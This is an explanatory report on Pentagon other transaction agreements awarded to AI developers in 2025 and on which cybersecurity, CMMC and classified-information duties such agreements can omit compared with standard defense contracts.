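# Other transaction agreements with AI companies and the security clauses they can omit

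## What is an other transaction agreement, and why did AI companies receive them?

An other transaction agreement, or OT agreement, is a legally binding deal between the US government and an outside party that is not a procurement contract, a grant or a cooperative agreement. The Defense Department, also called the Department of War since September 2025, uses these agreements mostly to develop new technology or to test existing technology in military settings. In July 2025, its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million (CDAO, 2025). The money was for "agentic AI workflows", in which an AI system carries out a task over several steps with some independence. The awards were prototype agreements, which are one kind of OT agreement, although CDAO called them "contract awards".

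An ordinary defense contract includes standard clauses on cybersecurity, personnel and data handling. These clauses are not automatically part of an OT agreement, so a company's security duties depend largely on what it negotiates with the government, along with any laws that apply to everyone.

### The rulebook that stays behind

Most federal agencies buy under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which sets rules for running competitions and prescribes much of the text of the resulting contract. The Defense Department adds its own Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS). The contracting officer, who signs for the government, inserts the clauses that the two regulations prescribe for that kind of purchase, including any on cybersecurity, rather than drafting them.

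Some of those clauses protect controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is government information that isn't classified but that a law, regulation or government-wide policy still requires its holders to protect, such as technical data about a weapon. The contracting rules are changing. Under the Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40*, contracting officers have used a revised FAR text on information security and supply chain security since February 1, 2026.

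A notice in the Federal Register (2023) confirms that neither rulebook applies to an OT agreement. The agreements officer who signs one has authority to negotiate for the government and bind it, but has no prescribed set of clauses to start from. *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, describes the starting point as a "blank sheet of paper".

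Congress defined other transaction agreements only by what they are not. In 10 U.S.C. 4021, it authorized transactions "other than" contracts, cooperative agreements and grants, and Inside Government Contracts' *DoD Rolls Out Proposed Changes to Prototype OTA Regulations* (2024) introduces them the same way. Congress wrote many of its purchasing laws specifically for procurement contracts, so those laws don't cover these agreements. *Other Transaction Agreements*, a training course from DARPA, the Defense Department's agency for high-risk research, lists requirements that don't apply, including the main competition statute, the government's cost accounting standards, the usual procedure for contract disputes, and mandatory flow-downs (duties to repeat a clause in agreements with subcontractors).

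OT agreements are still subject to laws that do not depend on the type of instrument. The Department of Defense's *Transactions Other Than Contracts, Grants, or Cooperative Agreements for Prototype Projects* (2024) gives fiscal and property law as examples, and DARPA's course adds export controls and the criminal law on false claims. An OT agreement also needs an offer, an acceptance, something of value on each side and an official with authority to sign, much like any commercial contract.

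### Research, prototype and production agreements

Under section 4021, the department can sign agreements for basic, applied or advanced research, typically on technology with both civilian and military uses. Congress expects the other party to pay about half the cost where practicable. *DoW Other Transactions*, a guide from MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, notes that a research agreement does not authorize the department to move on to production.

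Prototype agreements come under 10 U.S.C. 4022. In these agreements, the department is more like an ordinary buyer because it wants something built, adapted or tested for its own use. If the prototype succeeds, section 4022 also allows a production agreement to supply or sustain the result. The 2025 AI awards were made under section 4022, so the remaining legal question is how a $200 million AI project meets that section's requirements.

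### Section 4022, step by step

The U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects* covers far more than the first working model of a machine. Since December 2022, its definition of a prototype project has included "a pilot or novel application of commercial technologies for defense purposes", as well as agile development and the demonstration of operational utility. Adapting an existing AI model to military planning or logistics easily fits the first description.

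The project must also be directly relevant to the mission effectiveness of the department's personnel, or to improving systems and equipment that it uses or proposes to acquire. Congress loosened this test in the same 2022 amendment by replacing "military personnel" with "personnel of the Department of Defense", which makes it easier to cover AI tools for civilian staff and office work. Section 4022 is still not a general power to buy software, and a subscription to a finished product, with nothing to pilot or adapt, would be hard to justify under it.

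**Does the company qualify?** The department needs at least one of four conditions:

- A nontraditional defense contractor or nonprofit research institution participates to a significant extent.
- All significant participants outside the federal government are small businesses or nontraditional defense contractors.
- Sources other than the federal government pay at least one third of the project's total cost.
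- The agency's senior procurement executive finds in writing that exceptional circumstances justify the arrangement.

A company of any size can count as "nontraditional." The term covers any firm that, for at least a year before the department seeks offers, has not performed a defense contract or subcontract subject to full coverage under the cost accounting standards. Firms selling on commercial terms can usually avoid these special bookkeeping rules. GAO classes Microsoft, which had $1.7 billion in OT obligations over fiscal years 2021 to 2024, as nontraditional.

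An AI developer with mostly commercial customers would therefore probably qualify. As the main performer, it would then satisfy the first condition on its own and owe no share of the cost. If the department instead relied on the third condition and paid the full $200 million, other sources would have to contribute at least $100 million. CDAO did not identify in its announcement which condition it used for any of the four companies.

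**Who has to approve it?** The answer depends on what the department expects the transaction to cost, with all options included.

| Transaction | Who decides | Required finding beyond the basic conditions | Notice to Congress under section 4022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, up to $100 million | Official with delegated authority | None | None |
| Prototype, above $100 million and up to $500 million | Head of the contracting activity* | Using the authority is essential to the project's success | None |
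| Prototype, above $500 million | Senior procurement executive* | Using the authority is essential to critical national security objectives | At least 30 days before |
| Follow-on production, above $100 million | A "covered official", such as a military department's acquisition executive | Using the authority is essential to critical national security objectives | At the time of the award |

*At DARPA, the Defense Innovation Unit and the Missile Defense Agency, the director decides.

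A $200 million award falls in the second row, assuming the department expects to spend up to the ceiling. The head of the contracting activity, the official in charge of a buying organization, must make the written finding and cannot delegate it. Until December 2024, the senior procurement executive, a more senior official, made this decision. Congress also moved approval for the top tier from the under secretaries to a lower level that month.

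The thresholds also apply to each transaction separately. The four AI ceilings add up to $800 million, but no single agreement comes near $500 million, so section 4022 did not require advance notice to the defense committees. None of the findings in the table concerns security, so an official can properly approve an award of this size under section 4022 without considering how the company will protect the department's data.

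Congress requires competition for prototype agreements only "to the maximum extent practicable". If the department chose the participants competitively and they complete the prototype successfully, it may give them the follow-on production work without a new competition, even if it did not mention production in the original request for proposals. The four conditions also no longer apply at this stage.

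The standard for success is fairly flexible. According to DARPA, a project can count as successful if an official determines in writing that it met its technical goals, satisfied the agreement's own metrics, or produced a particularly favorable or unexpected result. One part of a project can also be judged successful before the rest is finished. So the department could declare an AI pilot in one command a success and extend the system across the whole organization without asking rival developers to bid. Section 4022 sets no maximum value for that expansion, though one above $100 million needs the approval listed in the table's last row.

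The follow-on can be another OT agreement or a standard contract, and this may be the more important choice for security. A standard contract is subject to the FAR and the DFARS, while a production OT agreement is not, possibly for years of operational use. Ten of the 18 weapon programs GAO examined planned to switch to standard contracts for production, and officials said these reduced risk, for example by giving them a better view of costs. The sample was not meant to represent the whole department, and it is weighted heavily toward hardware. Space Force officials running a smaller, software-intensive project thought a follow-on OT agreement suited them better, and their project is perhaps the closer comparison for AI.

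### From a DARPA experiment to $18 billion a year

Congress first gave DARPA other transaction (OT) authority in 1989, for research only, and extended it to the whole Department of Defense in 1991. DARPA gained authority for prototypes in 1994, under a provision still widely known as section 845, and the rest of the department followed in 1996. In November 2015 Congress moved prototype authority into the permanent code and made follow-on production much more practical by no longer requiring officials to fix the number of units and their target prices before the first award. Two years later it doubled the approval thresholds to their present levels and told the secretary of defense to establish a preference for OT agreements in science, technology and prototyping programs. The 2022 definition of a prototype is the most recent of the changes that matter most for AI.

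After the law changed, the department's annual obligations for prototype and production work rose from $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2016 to more than $18 billion in fiscal year 2024, according to GAO. Prototype agreements accounted for about 90 percent of the $62.9 billion obligated from 2021 to 2024, but production agreements were growing and reached about $2 billion in 2024.

The available figures for fiscal year 2025 come from market-research firms. GovSpend's *Other Transactions (OTs)* counts $18.3 billion in other transactions across all federal agencies, slightly less than the year before and 2.3 percent of federal awards. GovWin's *Trends in Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority, FY 2023-2025* likewise describes defense spending through other transactions as steady, with a dip in 2025. The AI agreements have a combined ceiling of $800 million, less than a twentieth of GovSpend's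 total, and the department need not spend that much.

### Speed, access and the orders of 2025

The department says it uses these agreements mainly because they are faster and because they attract companies that otherwise avoid defense work. In its announcement, CDAO presented the awards as proof that defense buying can keep pace with new technology. According to DARPA's course, private firms now lead in many technologies that the military wants, and they dislike slow procurement, government-specific accounting and the government's demands over intellectual property.

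Both reasons are plausible, but the evidence for each is limited given the amount of spending. On speed, Space Force officials told GAO that a prototype agreement had cut two to three months from a selection process they expected to take five. That is one case, and DARPA's course also includes the complaint that these agreements can take longer than traditional research contracts when staff are inexperienced. On access, about 94 percent of obligations from 2021 to 2024 went to agreements with significant nontraditional participation, but the department does not know how much of that $59 billion reached the nontraditional firms. Four of the ten vendors with the largest totals were traditional defense contractors.

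The agreements with the AI companies were not really needed for access to models. In the same announcement, CDAO described other channels for commercial AI: an Army workspace powered by the company Ask Sage, models embedded in the department's existing data platforms, and a partnership with the General Services Administration, the government's central buying agency. The agreements added the developers' own staff, working directly on military uses. That is a reasonable goal, and a prototype agreement suits it, but it is a narrower justification than saying the companies would not otherwise work with the department.

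By then officials also had instructions to prefer OT agreements. On March 6, 2025, the secretary of defense made them the default for programs on the software acquisition pathway, the department's fast track for software. An executive order of April 9 set a first preference for commercial solutions and a general preference for OT agreements across defense acquisition. CDAO announced the AI awards three months later. The department repeated these preferences in its Acquisition Transformation Strategy that November.

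Congress also expanded commercial solutions openings, a simplified form of competition for commercial products and services, in the defense act for fiscal year 2026, according to Nextgov's *NDAA* (2026). These openings can lead to OT agreements, and a company that wins an openly competed award can become eligible for follow-on production without competing again.

### A current statute and a regulation from 2004

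Section 4022 has barely changed since the AI awards. PolicyRisk's *Authority of the Department of Defense to Carry Out Certain Prototype Projects*, a copy of the section updated on September 23, 2026, differs from the December 2024 text only in the spelling of "Under Secretary". Counsel Stack's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects* also records a separate permission from December 2025 for a single military housing project unrelated to AI. The next annual defense act may bring more changes, because the *HR 8800 National Defense Authorization Act For Fiscal Year 2027 Chairman Mark*, a House committee chairman's draft, has a section on moving OT prototypes rapidly into use.

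The department's own regulation, part 3 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, dates from 2004 and still describes prototype projects as ones directly relevant to weapons or weapon systems. In September 2024 the department proposed a revision to match the statute. Learn Laws' *Department of War Unveils Regulatory Priorities* (2026) reports that the August 2026 regulatory agenda gave the previous month, July 2026, as the expected date for final action. The department does not appear to have issued a final rule.

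How much this matters is debatable. Inside Government Contracts notes that Congress's changes bind the department whether or not it updates the regulation, but a court can hold an agency to its own rules. *Expanding Other Transaction Authority* (Kwastel and Murphy, 2026) discusses *Telesto Group v. United States*, a dispute over an Army business software system. The Court of Federal Claims said in a footnote that part 3 limits these agreements to weapon systems and that a challenge on this ground might have succeeded, but it did not decide the point because the plaintiff had not raised it. CDAO intended its AI awards to cover business and enterprise systems, among other uses, so at least some of that work falls in the same gap between statute and regulation.

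Kwastel and Murphy, who write for MITRE, want to rescind part 3 altogether. They also want Congress to add a section 4022a for purely commercial purchases, with no research or prototype required. The department could then buy ordinary access to a finished AI model under an OT agreement, and routine use would begin without the FAR and DFARS clauses.

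## Which security clauses does a standard defense contract carry that an OT agreement can leave out?

Each standard clause has a prescription, a rule for when contracting officers should insert it. The prescription for DFARS 252.204-7012, the main cybersecurity clause in defense contracts, covers "solicitations and contracts". An OT agreement is not a procurement contract, so the agreements officer can leave the clause out without a waiver.

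The officer can still propose the clause, verbatim or modified, but it applies only if the company agrees. With a standard contract, a company that dislikes the clause usually has to accept it or not bid.

In 2026, the Department of Defense moved most of the prescriptions that matter here into a new DFARS part 240. It used a class deviation, which is an order to use replacement text before the formal rules change. Most of the clauses kept their old numbers, but the clause on government security assessments, which was 252.204-7020 in the clause texts that the Department of Defense (2025) published in November 2025, is now 252.240-7997.

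| Clause | Subject | When contracting officers insert it |
|---|---|---|
| FAR 52.204-21 | Basic protection of nonpublic contract information | The company's systems may hold such information |
| DFARS 252.204-7012 | Protection of CUI and reporting of cyber incidents | All contracts, except purely off-the-shelf purchases |
| DFARS 252.240-7997 | Government assessments of the company's security | All contracts, except purely off-the-shelf purchases |
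| DFARS 252.204-7021 | CMMC status | The program office requires a CMMC level |
| DFARS 252.239-7010 | Cloud services | The contract is for information technology services |
| DFARS 252.204-7000 | Release of information to outsiders | The company will see or produce sensitive unclassified information |
| DFARS 252.204-7004 | Antiterrorism training | Staff need routine physical access to a federal facility or base |

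### The basic clause, FAR 52.204-21

The least demanding of these clauses protects federal contract information, which is information not meant for public release that the government provides or a company generates under a contract to develop or deliver a product or service. The term excludes simple transactional details, such as those needed to process a payment. In an AI project, unpublished test results and delivery schedules would usually count.

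FAR 52.204-21 requires 15 basic controls, such as limiting access to authorized users, wiping storage media before disposal and scanning for malicious code. Most companies with a competent IT department already do these things. The clause does not require contractors to report a breach.

The revised FAR part 40 has a new 52.240 series of clause numbers, but lawyers still refer to FAR 52.204-21 by its old number. *DoW Review Pauses Parts of the CMMC Program*, a note by the law firm Taft on the events of July 2026, lists that clause and DFARS 252.204-7012 as ones contractors must still follow.

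An OT agreement can leave out the definition of federal contract information as well as the controls that protect it. The term covers information provided or generated "under a contract", so on a strict reading it would not cover test results a company produced under an OT agreement. An agreements officer who wants this protection should therefore define the information in the agreement and not just use the term.

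### What DFARS 252.204-7012 protects

Clause 7012, as contractors call it, protects "covered defense information", which is unclassified information that meets two tests. First, it must be CUI, meaning either technical information with a military or space application whose release the government restricts, or information in another category of the government's CUI registry. Second, it must be connected to the contract, either because the department marked or otherwise identified it and gave it to the company, or because the company collected, developed, received, used, transmitted or stored it in support of the work.

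A company can therefore create covered defense information without receiving any. The clause's definition of technical information includes data sets, source code and executable code, so an AI developer that builds a military data set could be producing protected material from the start. It is less clear whether the definition covers model weights. Controlled technical information excludes information that is lawfully public without restrictions.

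The security duties apply to any unclassified system that the company owns or operates, or that someone else operates for it, if the system processes, stores or transmits this information. The clause doesn't cover the rest of the company's network, which gives companies a reason to build a small, separate network for defense work.

### The security standard and the cloud

Clause 7012 requires "adequate security", meaning protection in proportion to the likelihood and consequences of a loss. For a company's own systems, the minimum is NIST SP 800-171, the federal list of security requirements for CUI held outside the government. Revision 2 has 110 requirements in areas such as access control, encryption, audit logs and incident response.

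The codified text of the clause referred to whichever revision was in effect when the department issued the solicitation. The June 2026 text specifies Revision 2, although NIST published Revision 3 in 2024. A company that wants to depart from a requirement must ask in writing, and the department's chief information officer decides whether the requirement doesn't apply or an alternative measure works equally well.

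The clause's deadline for implementing the standard passed on December 31, 2017, so an AI company signing its first standard defense contract in 2026 gets no grace period under the clause, even if it has never handled government data. A company with little defense business might prefer an OT agreement to avoid this burden.

Many companies, including AI developers, keep their data with an outside cloud provider. If a contractor uses one for covered defense information, it must make sure the provider's security is equivalent to the Moderate baseline of FedRAMP, the government's program for assessing cloud services. The provider must also comply with 7012's rules on reporting incidents, preserving evidence and giving the department access. The contractor itself has to get the provider to agree to these terms, which can be difficult for a small customer of a very large cloud company.

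A different rule applies when the company runs an information technology service on the government's behalf. If that service is cloud computing, 7012 requires the company to follow DFARS 252.239-7010. This clause requires the provider to meet the security requirements in the department's cloud requirements guide, which is the source of the Impact Levels. It also limits what the provider may do with government data and normally requires that data to stay in the United States.

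An AI project can involve both arrangements. A model that a company hosts for military users would probably come under the cloud clause. If the company's engineers copy users' files to an office server to debug the model, and those files contain covered defense information, the server comes under NIST SP 800-171. An OT agreement that specifies an Impact Level for the hosted model but has no terms for the company's own network would cover only the hosted model.

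### Reporting, evidence and access

A contractor must report a cyber incident to the department within 72 hours of discovering it. An incident includes any action through a computer network that has an actual or potentially adverse effect on a system or its information, so a company may have to report one without proof that anything was stolen. The duty applies only if the incident affects a covered system, the protected information on it, or the company's ability to provide support that the contract designates as operationally critical. An intrusion into an unrelated part of the company, such as its consumer chatbot, would not normally trigger a report under 7012.

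The company must preserve complete copies, or images, of the affected systems and the relevant monitoring and network traffic data for at least 90 days after it submits the report. If the department asks, the company must also provide further information or equipment that investigators need for forensic analysis.

In return, the government must protect proprietary information it obtains through this process, although it may share it with certain others, including law enforcement and organizations helping to diagnose the incident. Another clause, 252.204-7009, restricts what support contractors can do with such information and lets the company that reported the incident sue them for misuse. The department's rules also state that an incident report is not, by itself, evidence of inadequate security. These protections encourage companies to be candid, and an OT agreement that omits the clauses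 may also lack the protections.

The assessment clause, 252.240-7997, lets the department check compliance. The contractor must give government assessors access to its facilities, systems and staff when an assessment requires it. In a "Medium" assessment, the assessors review documents and earlier assessments and talk to the contractor. In a "High" assessment, they also examine the systems and have the contractor demonstrate that those systems match its security plan. The contractor has 14 business days to rebut the findings before the department posts the score in a database that department personnel can consult.

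### Subcontractors

Under clause 7012's flow-down requirement, the contractor must include the clause in any subcontract that involves covered defense information or operationally critical support, changing only the names of the parties. Subcontractors report incidents directly to the department and pass the report number up the chain to the prime contractor.

As a result, an AI developer can have fewer contractual security obligations when the department relies on it more directly. If the developer supplies its model through a defense firm that holds a standard contract, and the work involves CUI, it must meet all the requirements in 7012. If it did the same work directly for the department under an OT agreement with no cybersecurity terms, the agreement would not impose any of those requirements.

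### Publicity, personnel and suppliers

Under DFARS 252.204-7000, a company may not release unclassified information about the contract or any related program to outsiders without the contracting officer's written approval. It must request approval at least 10 business days before the release. The clause exempts information that is already public and work that the contracting officer has determined in writing to be fundamental research. For an AI developer, the clause would cover a blog post about how its model performed in a military trial, or a technical paper that used the results. Under an OT agreement with neither this clause nor another confidentiality term, the company could decide for itself whether to publish much of that information.

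The personnel clause in this group, DFARS 252.204-7004, requires staff who need routine physical access to a federal facility or military installation to complete antiterrorism awareness training within 30 days and every year after that. It doesn't require a background check, and someone who works on military data from the company's own office doesn't need the training.

A rule in NIST SP 800-171 matters more for such a person. It requires companies to screen people before giving them access to systems that hold CUI. An OT agreement that omits 7012 also omits this requirement, unless the parties put it back. Classified work has its own personnel rules, which do not depend on 7012.

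The department's revised rules also cover suppliers. Clause 252.204-7018 bars contractors from supplying nuclear deterrence or homeland defense missions with equipment or services that depend on telecommunications equipment from Huawei, ZTE or certain other Chinese and Russian sources. A contractor that finds such equipment during the work must report it within three business days. Another supply chain clause, 252.239-7018, goes into contracts for information technology that is part of, or supports, a national security system. Several supplier restrictions come from statutes, however, so leaving out a clause does not necessarily remove the restriction.

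### When a standard contract omits the clauses too

Standard contracts do not always carry these protections. The prescriptions for 7012, the assessment clause and the CMMC clause all exempt purchases solely of commercially available off-the-shelf (COTS) items. The FAR defines these as commercial products sold in substantial quantities in the ordinary market and offered to the government without modification. FAR 52.204-21 has a similar exception.

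The exemption covers only awards that consist entirely of COTS items, so the three DFARS clauses still apply to commercial services and to commercial products that a company modifies for the government. In the Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2025), the rule that put CMMC into defense contracts, officials answered several requests for clarification by repeating this requirement and citing the FAR definition. They also acknowledged that the department does not track how many awards qualify, so it is unknown how often standard contracts omit the clauses for this reason.

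Software that the department installs unchanged on its own computers could plausibly be COTS. Ordinary access to a hosted AI model is less clear, because the FAR definition refers to items of supply and a hosted model looks more like a service. A project to adapt a model for military planning would be hard to fit into the COTS exemption, yet an AI purchase is eligible for a prototype agreement because it involves piloting or adapting a model. A standard contract therefore probably would have included 7012 for most work under the AI agreements, though it might have omitted the clause for a plain software purchase, as an OT agreement can.

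A clause may also have little effect even when a contract includes it. If a company never handles covered defense information, most of the requirements in DFARS 252.204-7012 don't apply to its work. For a pilot that uses only public documents, choosing a standard contract or an OT agreement could make little practical difference to security.

### An intruder on the server

Suppose an AI company is adapting a model to schedule aircraft maintenance. The department has given the company's engineers marked CUI about parts and repairs, which they keep on a server in the company's own network. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, the security team discovers that an intruder has logged in to the server with an employee's password. Under a standard contract with clause 7012, the company would have the following duties.

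| Time | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Hour 0, Monday 9 a.m. | Preserve images of every system it knows the incident affected, plus relevant monitoring and traffic data. The 72 hours start now, even if the intruder got in weeks ago. |
| Hours 0 to 72 | Look for compromised computers, servers, data and user accounts, including on other systems that the intruder may have reached. |
| By hour 72, Thursday 9 a.m. | Report the incident through the department's online portal. |
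| Once it isolates any malicious software | Send the software to the Defense Department's Cyber Crime Center, and not to the contracting officer. |
| For at least 90 days after the report | Keep the images and data while the department decides whether it wants them. |
| When the department asks | Provide the preserved material for a damage assessment, and access to any other information or equipment that a forensic analysis needs. |

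Potential harm is enough to count as an incident, so the company has to report within three days even if it doesn't yet know whether the intruder copied the files. It has to keep images of the affected systems for at least 90 days after it reports. It also needs a department-approved digital certificate to submit the report, and a company that doesn't already have one could lose much of the three days getting it.

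After the report, the contracting officer must consult the department's cybersecurity staff before judging whether the company complied with the clause. If the server had belonged to an outside cloud provider, the company would have had to ensure that the provider followed the same reporting and preservation rules.

Now suppose the company holds the same files under an OT agreement with no cybersecurity terms. The agreement gives the department no right to a report by Thursday or later. The company could wipe and rebuild the server on Monday afternoon to get its engineers working again, which would destroy the evidence of which files the intruder took. The department could ask to inspect the server only if it knew about the intrusion. The company might well agree, since it presumably wants the follow-on work.

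Laws that apply regardless of the agreement may still require the company to protect some of the information or report the breach. If the same server holds covered defense information from a standard contract or subcontract, 7012 applies through that contract, and the company must report within 72 hours. This is more likely for a large technology firm with many government customers than for a company whose only defense work is one prototype agreement.

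The 72-hour reporting rule is perhaps the hardest part of 7012 for the department to replace. A well-run company may meet most of NIST SP 800-171 anyway, because it has valuable secrets and other demanding customers. It has much less reason to tell the military quickly about an embarrassing breach.

### Does CMMC apply to OT agreements?

Clause 7012 doesn't require companies to prove beforehand that they have implemented NIST SP 800-171, so the department created CMMC to check compliance before it awards a contract. At Level 1, a company assesses itself each year on the basic controls for federal contract information. Level 2 covers NIST SP 800-171, and depending on the contract, the company either assesses itself or hires an accredited outside assessor. Government assessors carry out Level 3 assessments. Level 2 and 3 assessments are valid for three years, and a company official affirms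 continued compliance each year.

The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024) established the program in 32 CFR part 170, effective December 16, 2024. The DFARS rule added the contract clause, effective November 10, 2025. If a solicitation specifies a CMMC level, the contracting officer must check the department's database and may not award the contract to a company without a current status at that level.

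The first rule arguably covers OT agreements, which are contracts in the everyday sense. Title 32 contains national defense regulations generally, including the department's rules on prototype agreements, so "contract" might have a broader meaning there than in the procurement rules. *The CMMC Transition and Its Cybersecurity Implications*, from the Defense Department information center CSIAC, describes the program as applying to all contracts in which a company will handle federal contract information or CUI on its own systems.

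PubKGroup's *Cyber and Other Transaction Agreements* reports that Katie Arrington, then the department's chief information security officer for acquisition, said during the COVID-19 pandemic that OT agreements would be subject to CMMC. Her statement is good evidence of what the department intended at the time, but she made it years before either of the current rules took effect, so it doesn't establish what those rules require.

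The DFARS rule suggests the opposite. Its clause goes into "solicitations and contracts, task orders, or delivery orders", and it bars contracting officers from making awards to companies without the required status. During the public comment period, someone asked whether CMMC was necessary for a memorandum of understanding or another data-sharing arrangement "that is not a 'contract.'" The Department of Defense replied by explaining when the clause goes into solicitations and contracts, which did not really answer the question. The reply is weak evidence about OT agreements because the commenter hadn't mentioned them, but the department could have said the rule reached beyond contracts and did not.

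CMMC probably does not apply to an OT agreement automatically. Even if part 170 uses "contract" in the broad sense, the department enforces CMMC through a clause and an award check that belong to the procurement system. A program office that wants CMMC in an OT agreement can ask the agreements officer to negotiate it, but the company could offer something else in its place.

### The suspension of CMMC Phase 2

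The department planned to introduce CMMC in phases. Phase 1 began in November 2025 and relied mainly on self-assessment. Phase 2 was due on November 10, 2026, and would have begun to require outside assessments for companies that handle CUI, but the department suspended Phase 2 on July 13, 2026.

The Department of War's official announcement, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), left CMMC's Phase 1 self-assessments in place. According to the department, its CIO, Kirsten Davies, blamed "prohibitive compliance costs" and bureaucracy, especially for small businesses. Taft says the department also wanted to check CMMC against its recent orders to deliver new capabilities faster and lower barriers for nontraditional companies. The department gives much the same reasons for using OT agreements.

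There were two memoranda, as Fuentes, Nagel and colleagues (2026), in *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements*, explain. One created a CMMC Reform Task Force and asked industry for comments in seven areas by August 14. The other told contracting officers what to do with current solicitations and contracts. The class deviation then put the second memorandum into the acquisition rules:

- Program offices may still require a self-assessment at Level 1 or Level 2.
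- Companies must still comply with NIST SP 800-171 Revision 2 under clause 7012.
- Contracting officers must amend open solicitations that contain the suspended requirements as soon as practicable.
- They must remove those requirements from existing contracts before exercising the next option, or in the next scheduled administrative modification.

Under the replacement rules, as in the original plan, the CMMC clause is due to go into every contract that requires a company to handle federal contract information or CUI on its own systems from November 10, 2028, except for pure COTS purchases. The task force's work could change that too.

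The suspension was partly foreseeable. GAO had reviewed the department's rollout plans as of September 2025 and found that they addressed six of the seven elements of a sound strategy. The plans only partly addressed the other element, identifying outside factors that might keep the program from meeting its goals.

The task force had 60 days, until mid-September, to recommend "realistic, scalable security measures", according to McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements Launches 60 Day Review* (2026). On September 9, officials were still reviewing the comments and weighing their next steps, DefenseScoop reported. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) puts the response at more than 1,100 submissions and 10,000 pages. Davies said over half of the respondents supported the pause, which isn't very surprising, since they were contractors who would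 have had to pay for the assessments.

Some of the feedback also applies to 7012, including contractors' complaint that the department marks CUI inconsistently. If they are right, companies can't always tell which of their systems the clause covers, and any OT agreement that borrowed the clause would have the same problem. Davies also said that CMMC should become more dynamic and depend less on point-in-time assessments, citing the threat from advanced AI. By late October, the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

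During the pause, the department is relying on self-assessments and government-led evaluations to enforce NIST SP 800-171. A company with a standard contract may therefore not face an outside assessor for now, so standard contracts and OT agreements differ less in verification than the department had planned. Standard contracts still impose the same security duties that OT agreements can leave out.

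## Which security duties apply whatever the agreement says?

Some security rules apply to "agreements" of any kind, or to everyone in the country, so they still apply under an OT agreement even though the FAR and the DFARS don't.

Some security rules bind the company directly, so the wording of the agreement makes little difference. Others require officials to put certain terms in the agreement, and if the officials leave them out, the company may have no duty to follow them. The law supplies most of the security terms for classified work, but unclassified work depends much more on whether the agreements officer inserted the right terms.

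### Classified work

The main rules for companies are in eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), the online text of 32 CFR part 117, and apply to any commercial entity that the executive branch grants access to classified information. eCFR's *Acronyms and Definitions* defines a "classified contract" as "any contract, license, agreement, or grant" that requires a contractor and its employees to have such access. eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program (NISP)* (2018), the text of a companion regulation, part 2004, defines "contracts or agreements" just as broadly, as "any type of arrangement between an agency and an entity". Neither definition names OT agreements, but it is hard to see how one could fall outside them.

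Part 117 appears to bind the company directly, while part 2004 describes the manual as applying through FAR clauses or equivalent terms. The difference would matter only if an official gave a company classified files under an agreement with no security clause. Even then, the company would have a weak case for ignoring the manual, because part 117 defines a "contractor" as any entity the government has cleared, and only cleared companies may receive the files.

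The agreements officer may not leave the clause out anyway. Under eCFR's *Security classification requirements and guidance*, another part of the 2004 regulation, the buying office must put FAR 52.204-2, the standard clause for classified work, or an equivalent set of requirements into every contract or agreement that needs classified access. The office must also attach a security classification specification, which covers:

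- which information is classified, and at what level
- where the company may see and store it
- which classification guides apply
- what the company may disclose about the agreement

For defense contracts, this specification is DD Form 254, which the Department of the Army (2014) describes as the way to convey security requirements, classification guidance and handling procedures. The regulation allows "equivalent guidance", so an OT agreement could use another document, though there is little reason to create one. A company that receives classified work without a specification must notify the buying office, and then its security agency if the office doesn't respond.

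These duties depend on whether the company's staff have access to classified information. Suppose a developer delivers a copy of its model, and government staff install and run it on a classified network. If nobody at the company sees classified information, the agreement may not be a classified contract. It becomes one if the developer's engineers need to log in to that network to fix the model. Part 117 also covers work that doesn't require knowledge of classified information, if reasonable physical measures can't stop staff from seeing or overhearing it.

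The Defense Department is the responsible security agency for most defense work, and its Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) runs the program day to day. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), part of the National Archives, oversees policy across the government. A company that can't meet one of the manual's requirements must ask its security agency for a waiver and propose an alternative, so it can't settle this with the agreements officer.

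### Clearing the company

A company needs a facility clearance before it can see classified information. Despite the name, the clearance is a decision about the company as a business, and the company needs a separate approval to store classified material.

A company needs a government buying office or an already cleared company to sponsor it for a clearance, and can't apply on its own. The sponsor can do this as early as the bidding stage if bidders need classified access. The company must be organized under US law, be located in the United States or its territories, and have a record of integrity. It also needs cleared people in three roles, though one person can hold more than one: the senior management official, the facility security officer and the insider threat official.

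The senior management official is the person in charge of the company, so an AI developer can't limit security clearances to a small government sales team. Other powerful executives and major shareholders must either obtain clearances or, if the security agency allows it, be formally excluded from classified information by a board resolution.

An uncleared developer can't lead a project by leaving all the classified work to cleared subcontractors, because the lead company needs a clearance at least as high as its subcontractors'. The developer could instead work as a subcontractor on the unclassified part of a project that a cleared company leads.

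The security agency can clear newcomers faster by granting an interim clearance, or a limited one for a single, narrowly defined agreement. For a limited clearance, the buying office must explain the compelling need and formally accept the risk. These options help the department bring in a company with no defense history, but they also give officials some discretion over how much protection to require before work starts.

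A company with a clearance must inspect its own security program at least once a year and accept government reviews, some of them unannounced. It must report any loss of classified information and immediately report a cyber incident on a classified system that the department has approved. It must also tell the FBI about actual, probable or possible espionage "at any of its locations", which is a broader duty than the others because it also covers parts of the company that don't do classified work.

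Otherwise, a clearance imposes few duties on the company to secure its unclassified network. Part 117 leaves cyber incidents on unclassified systems to "contract requirements", and it puts compliance with the CUI rules outside the program. DCSA may assess a cleared company's protection of CUI during a review, but only if the classified agreement has CUI terms and the agency has told the company how it will assess them. A developer could therefore have an excellent classified facility but few contractual duties to protect its unclassified systems.

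### Foreign investors

The government also reviews foreign ownership, control or influence before it clears a company. The company reports its foreign interests on form SF 328. The security agency then assesses whether a foreign interest has the power to influence the company in a way that could expose classified information or harm classified work. Foreign loans and income can give an outsider influence, as can shareholdings.

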